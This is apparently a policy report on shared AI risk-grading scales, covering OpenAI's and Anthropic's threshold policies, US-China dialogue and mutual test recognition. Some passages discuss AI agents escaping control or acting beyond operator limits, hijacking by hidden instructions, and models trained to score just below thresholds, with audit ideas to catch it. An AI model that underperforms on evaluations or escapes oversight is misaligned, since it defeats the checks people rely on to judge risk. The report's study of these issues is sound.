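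The bigger disagreement is over how to respond to a given level. OpenAI responded to Astra's "Critical" rating by restricting who could use its most advanced cyber functions. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access, and TechCentral reports that he released his latest model as open source. Even if both companies agreed that a model was "Critical", OpenAI would still want to restrict it, while Zhipu might want to release it openly.

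Hot Air predicts that no Chinese company will let Western auditors into its laboratories. Anyone can still download and test models whose weights are public, as NIST's AI centre did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. But these tests come too late to stop a model's release, and they can't cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

### Where the US–China dialogue stands

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in September 2026. On 25 September the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November, but by the start of December neither appeared to have announced a common threshold or test.

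Amodei welcomes the hotline and wants more coordination with China on safety. He also wants the US to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off its remote access to data centres. A Chinese official could easily conclude that a shared scale would become another reason to restrict Chinese companies. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, a foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook".

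The two governments may find it easier to agree on how to grade incidents than models. A country can report that an AI agent has escaped and damaged someone's systems without revealing what its best models can do. The nuclear event scale also grades incidents, and each country rates its own.

American agencies already have a definition of an AI control incident that they could offer. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for developers, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach the limits its operator set. They also define near misses and recommend severity scoring.

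The definition would need to change before it could be used for a hotline. If a criminal hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the American agencies treat its actions as instructed, so they don't count the attack as a control incident. The operator can check this in its records, but the country under attack cannot. For a hotline, it would make more sense to grade an incident first by the damage and whether the agent is still running, and work out the cause later.

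An agreement to stop at a certain level would be harder still, because each government would want proof that the others had stopped. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend speeding up work on technologies that let parties who distrust each other verify an agreement. They present this as preparation, since they aren't certain that slowing AI development would do more good than harm.

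### Accepting each other's tests

Countries could also accept one another's test results without sharing a scale. They have done this with chemicals since 1981 under an OECD agreement. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical by the agreed methods, the other members must accept the data, but each decides for itself whether the chemical is safe enough to sell.

Suppose Britain tests an AI model on a cyber range with an agreed budget and set of tools, and the model completes 30 per cent of its attempts. If the threshold for "High" were 20 per cent in Britain and 50 per cent in the US, the model would be "High" in Britain but not in the US. Because both countries would be using the same measurement, anyone who knew the two thresholds could translate one label into the other, and the developer would need only one test. Countries could begin this way while they are still debating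 how much risk to accept, which is the question they are least likely to agree on.

Mutual recognition depends on countries trusting each other's testers. Britain, the US, the EU, Japan and several other governments have run joint tests since 2024 through a network of AI safety institutes, which China has not joined.

Secret benchmarks make mutual recognition harder. If American officials tell their British colleagues only that a model "passed", the British can't tell what it passed or convert the result to their own scale. One remedy comes from examination boards, which face a similar problem when they compare this year's paper with last year's. Both countries could run their secret tests on a few models with downloadable weights and exchange only the scores. These figures are invented:

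| Model | American secret test | British secret test |
|---|---|---|
| Open model 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Open model 2 | 30% | 40% |
| Open model 3 | 50% | 60% |
| New closed model | Not tested | 55% |

All three open models score 10 points higher on the British test, so the new model would probably score about 45 per cent on the American one. Neither country has to show the other its questions. In practice the gap would vary between models, and the countries would need many more than three open models. The conversion also works only if both tests measure the same ability. If one mainly tests finding flaws and the other mainly tests moving through a network, a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

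The US and China could try the same exchange without letting each other's inspectors into a laboratory, because both can download the open models. If their scores rose and fell together, each side would have some evidence that the other's testers were competent. It still wouldn't know whether those testers would report honestly on a closed model that only they could test.

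## Could a common scale weaken safety?

A common scale could leave people less safe than today's mix of company policies does. Careful developers might do less, assessors might keep using bad tests, and the public might stop paying attention. Some of these dangers would come with any shared set of levels, while others would arise only if developers were required to act when a level is reached.

### When the minimum becomes the norm

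Anterola and colleagues would allow developers to set stricter triggers than the common floor. A developer that does so pays for extra testing and delays, while a rival that only just meets the floor can also advertise that it complies. The floor may also start low, because a group that needs everyone's agreement tends to settle for what its least willing member will accept. The group would probably drop drastic measures first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies already differ on whether they would ever delete a model's weights or only pause development.

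The main reply is that competition lowers standards even without a shared minimum. Williams and colleagues warn that companies that compare their models with competitors' may weaken their own safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with less protection. OpenAI has a detailed clause for this case, which requires it to meet the conditions described earlier, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's, and share information to prove it. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

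Under this clause, the least careful company determines how far OpenAI's standards can fall. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 per cent of attacks and a rival's stopped 60 per cent, OpenAI could in principle lower its own rate to 61 per cent. It would first have to judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, but that is easier to argue once criminals can use the rival's model instead. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any such adjustment.

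Anthropic changed its policy before any rival had forced it to. Its original policy, which PC Gamer quotes, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might find it impossible to build the safeguards for the higher levels. Anthropic could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

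Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits the company to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

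Neither commitment applies if Anthropic is level with a careless rival, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that this leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releases.

A common scale could strengthen the second commitment. Anthropic expects to often lack the information needed to tell whether its competitors have contained the risk. If an outside body graded every developer's safeguards in the same way, Anthropic would have that information and could no longer claim to lack it.

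The evidence that competition lowers standards is mixed. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause and careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI became stricter in 2026 without a common minimum standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed work on Astra because its own framework required it. But OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it did not know whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards.

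OpenAI and Anthropic are also among the leaders, and companies that have fallen behind may be less restrained. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were losing a simulated race chose unsafe development more often. They also responded to their opponent's earlier behaviour. A game is weak evidence about companies, but it suggests that a floor would matter most for developers trying to catch up.

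Researchers could check whether a minimum standard was causing the strictest developers to weaken their safeguards. Suppose the standard covered cyberattacks but not biological weapons. If those developers' cyber safeguards became easier to jailbreak after it took effect, but their biological safeguards did not, the standard would be the likely cause.

### Immature tests that become permanent

A standard can stay in force after the science behind it has changed. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, set aside 1 per cent of computing power for elicitation, and called for a sixfold safety buffer between a tested model and a dangerous one. Anthropic replaced all three rules within 13 months. The three-month interval had led staff to test often rather than well, and nobody knew how large the buffer should be.

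Anthropic could correct these mistakes by itself, but if they had been written into a law or an international agreement, developers might have had to follow them for years. Even a good test can quickly become useless, as OpenAI found with ExploitBench. Studies with human participants, such as the long laboratory trial of biological risk that Anthropic supported, take so long that stronger models are available before the results are.

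A scale with dated versions would reduce this danger. A model might be rated "High (2027)", and that rating would keep its meaning after the 2028 version came out. The body in charge could run ten older models through both versions and publish the results. If three of them moved down a level, readers would know that the drop came from the change in the scale.

A common scale can also be revised too often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and few outsiders could have followed a common scale that changed at that rate. Each revision would give developers another chance to lobby for an easier test. A yearly revision, with an emergency procedure for tests that stop working, seems a reasonable compromise.

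The harm would show up as a growing gap between the official test and newer ones. The standard would be outdated if independent testers kept ranking models differently from the official scale, or if developers ran the required test but used another for their own decisions.

### Grading just below the line

A developer can avoid a warning level by testing half-heartedly, training its model to do badly on the test, or changing the level's definition. Inadequate testing can happen without bad intent. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the effect was probably small.

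Companies have changed their definitions several times, and have usually explained why.

| Date | Change | Company's reason | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic stops treating the ability to replicate autonomously as a trigger for ASL-3; it now prompts more testing | At the level first chosen, the ability does not need ASL-3 safeguards | No stated link to a particular model |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below | Capabilities do not fall naturally into discrete levels | Two months before it activated ASL-3 |
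| April 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion from its framework | Persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm | No stated link to a particular model |
| April and July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its threshold for automated AI research | The threshold was ambiguous and hard to put into practice | After it found an earlier version "increasingly difficult" to rule out |
| May 2026 | Anthropic revises its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | To match the threat more closely | Shortly before it released Fable 5 |

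The reasons are plausible, but thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* calls the argument for removing persuasion "entirely unpersuasive".

The change to automated AI research deserves the most suspicion, because Anthropic's models were already close to the threshold. Suppose a company's models improve by 16 points a year, as they did in the past, but would improve by only eight without help from AI. AI has doubled the rate of progress, yet under the July wording the company has not crossed the threshold, because the overall pace is unchanged. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and that a steady pace gives little reason to expect it. That is a fair reading of the danger, but it also lets a company become heavily dependent on AI research without triggering anything. (A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive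 cost would still cross the threshold.)

A company can also leave the threshold unchanged and decide for itself that it has met the duties attached. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a "Critical" model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a "Critical" standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but its Astra model reached it first. OpenAI paused some of the work, built stronger safeguards and judged them sufficient before it had published a new framework. The pause was real and costly, but outsiders had no published standard to check the judgement against.

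None of this proves that a company has deliberately graded a model too low. Both companies have also erred on the side of caution, adding safeguards when they could not tell whether a model had reached a threshold. The evidence that companies widely shift their thresholds is weaker than some commentators suggest. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* includes the claim that nine of 12 leading companies set thresholds "only to move the goalposts". But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted nine policies that contained thresholds, not nine companies that had moved them.

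A common scale would make it harder to redefine warning levels, since no company could edit the scale alone. It would do less to prevent half-hearted testing, and developers could aim for scores just below a known threshold. Auditors could look for scores that cluster there. If ten models scored within five points of a threshold, and each score was equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of nine or more falling below would be about 1 per cent. Auditors who saw such a result could give those models a fresh, secret test. A model would score low again if its developer had made it safer by removing dangerous knowledge, but probably not if the developer had only trained it to fail the official test.

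### The cost to small and open-weight developers

Large developers have the staff to help write a scale, and they can afford to comply with rules that smaller competitors cannot. A safety team that costs $10 million a year takes 0.05 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 per cent at one that earns $50 million. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* links to accusations that the largest developers are using safety to control the market.

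Tests need not be the main expense, because safeguards cost far more. The 72 attempts on the cyber range discussed earlier could use 7.2 billion tokens, which would cost $36,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. OpenAI's monitoring system uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors, and a small company would have to build a similar system as well as run it.

Anthropic recommends that developers whose models can help people make known biological weapons be required to make a strong case that the models will not make individuals and small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. As thezvi points out, an open-weight model presumably cannot meet this standard, because its users can remove the safeguards. More spending by the developer would not solve this problem. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain from such a rule.

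The best reply is to make the duties depend on the model's warning level. A small company with a weak model would then need little more than a test, which a public laboratory could run for free. Anthropic also wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, and would let a developer submit one analysis for a whole category of models. However, it would be a mistake to exempt companies based only on their size, because a small company can also release a dangerous model.

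For a highly dangerous open-weight model, the burden may be justified because nobody can recall the copies. It would be unfair if regulators restricted an open model while allowing a closed one that added as much expected harm after safeguards. It would also be a bad sign if small developers abandoned models that had never come near a threshold, or spent more on paperwork than on testing.

### Too many alarms, too much comfort

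People could stop heeding "Critical" warnings if they become routine, as happened with the American terrorism scale when it stayed at yellow. Astra, the first model rated "Critical", was also the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed. If every later flagship gets the same rating, customers may treat it as a label for new models rather than a warning.

Extra levels at the top and specific advice with each warning should limit warning fatigue. Designers could test this by comparing how many customers tightened their access controls after the first "Critical" notice and after the fifth. A steep drop would suggest fatigue if the danger had not also fallen.

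Low warning levels may do more harm than high ones, because people rarely question good news. A test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a low result cannot prove that the model is safe. OpenAI dropped "Low" and "Medium" from its scale because they had played no part in its decisions, and a useful side effect is that no model gets a reassuring label.

Sometimes the evidence supports neither a high level nor a low one. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that it is high. An assessor with only "high" and "low" to choose from would have to guess. A common scale should therefore include "undetermined". It should also replace "Low" with something like "threshold not reached in tests up to June 2027".

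An experiment could show whether the wording of a warning level matters. Researchers would give security staff the same test results, labelled "Low" for half the staff and "threshold not reached" for the rest, and ask which precautions they would drop. If the "Low" group dropped more, the label would be falsely reassuring them.

### Levels without automatic duties

Bad tests and misleading labels would do harm even if warning levels required nothing of developers, because people would still act on them. The other objections depend mostly on levels carrying requirements. Without requirements, developers would have less reason to assign low levels, small companies would not have to buy safeguards, and stricter companies would have no common minimum to lower their safeguards to.

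A scale meant only to inform might end up triggering duties set by others. The payment card industry attached its own rules to the software vulnerability score CVSS, and an insurer or a government could do the same with AI warning levels. The scale's designer would then face all the problems of automatic duties without having chosen those duties.

Removing consequences would also remove a reason to improve safeguards. Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content because its policy required it to meet the ASL-3 standard. Problems arose with very expensive duties, such as a pause, and with thresholds that nobody could measure precisely. A company facing both has a strong incentive to dispute its grade or rewrite the rule.

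Less burdensome duties avoid much of this. When Anthropic found it hard to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. The public got the evidence without anyone having to settle the model's grade first.
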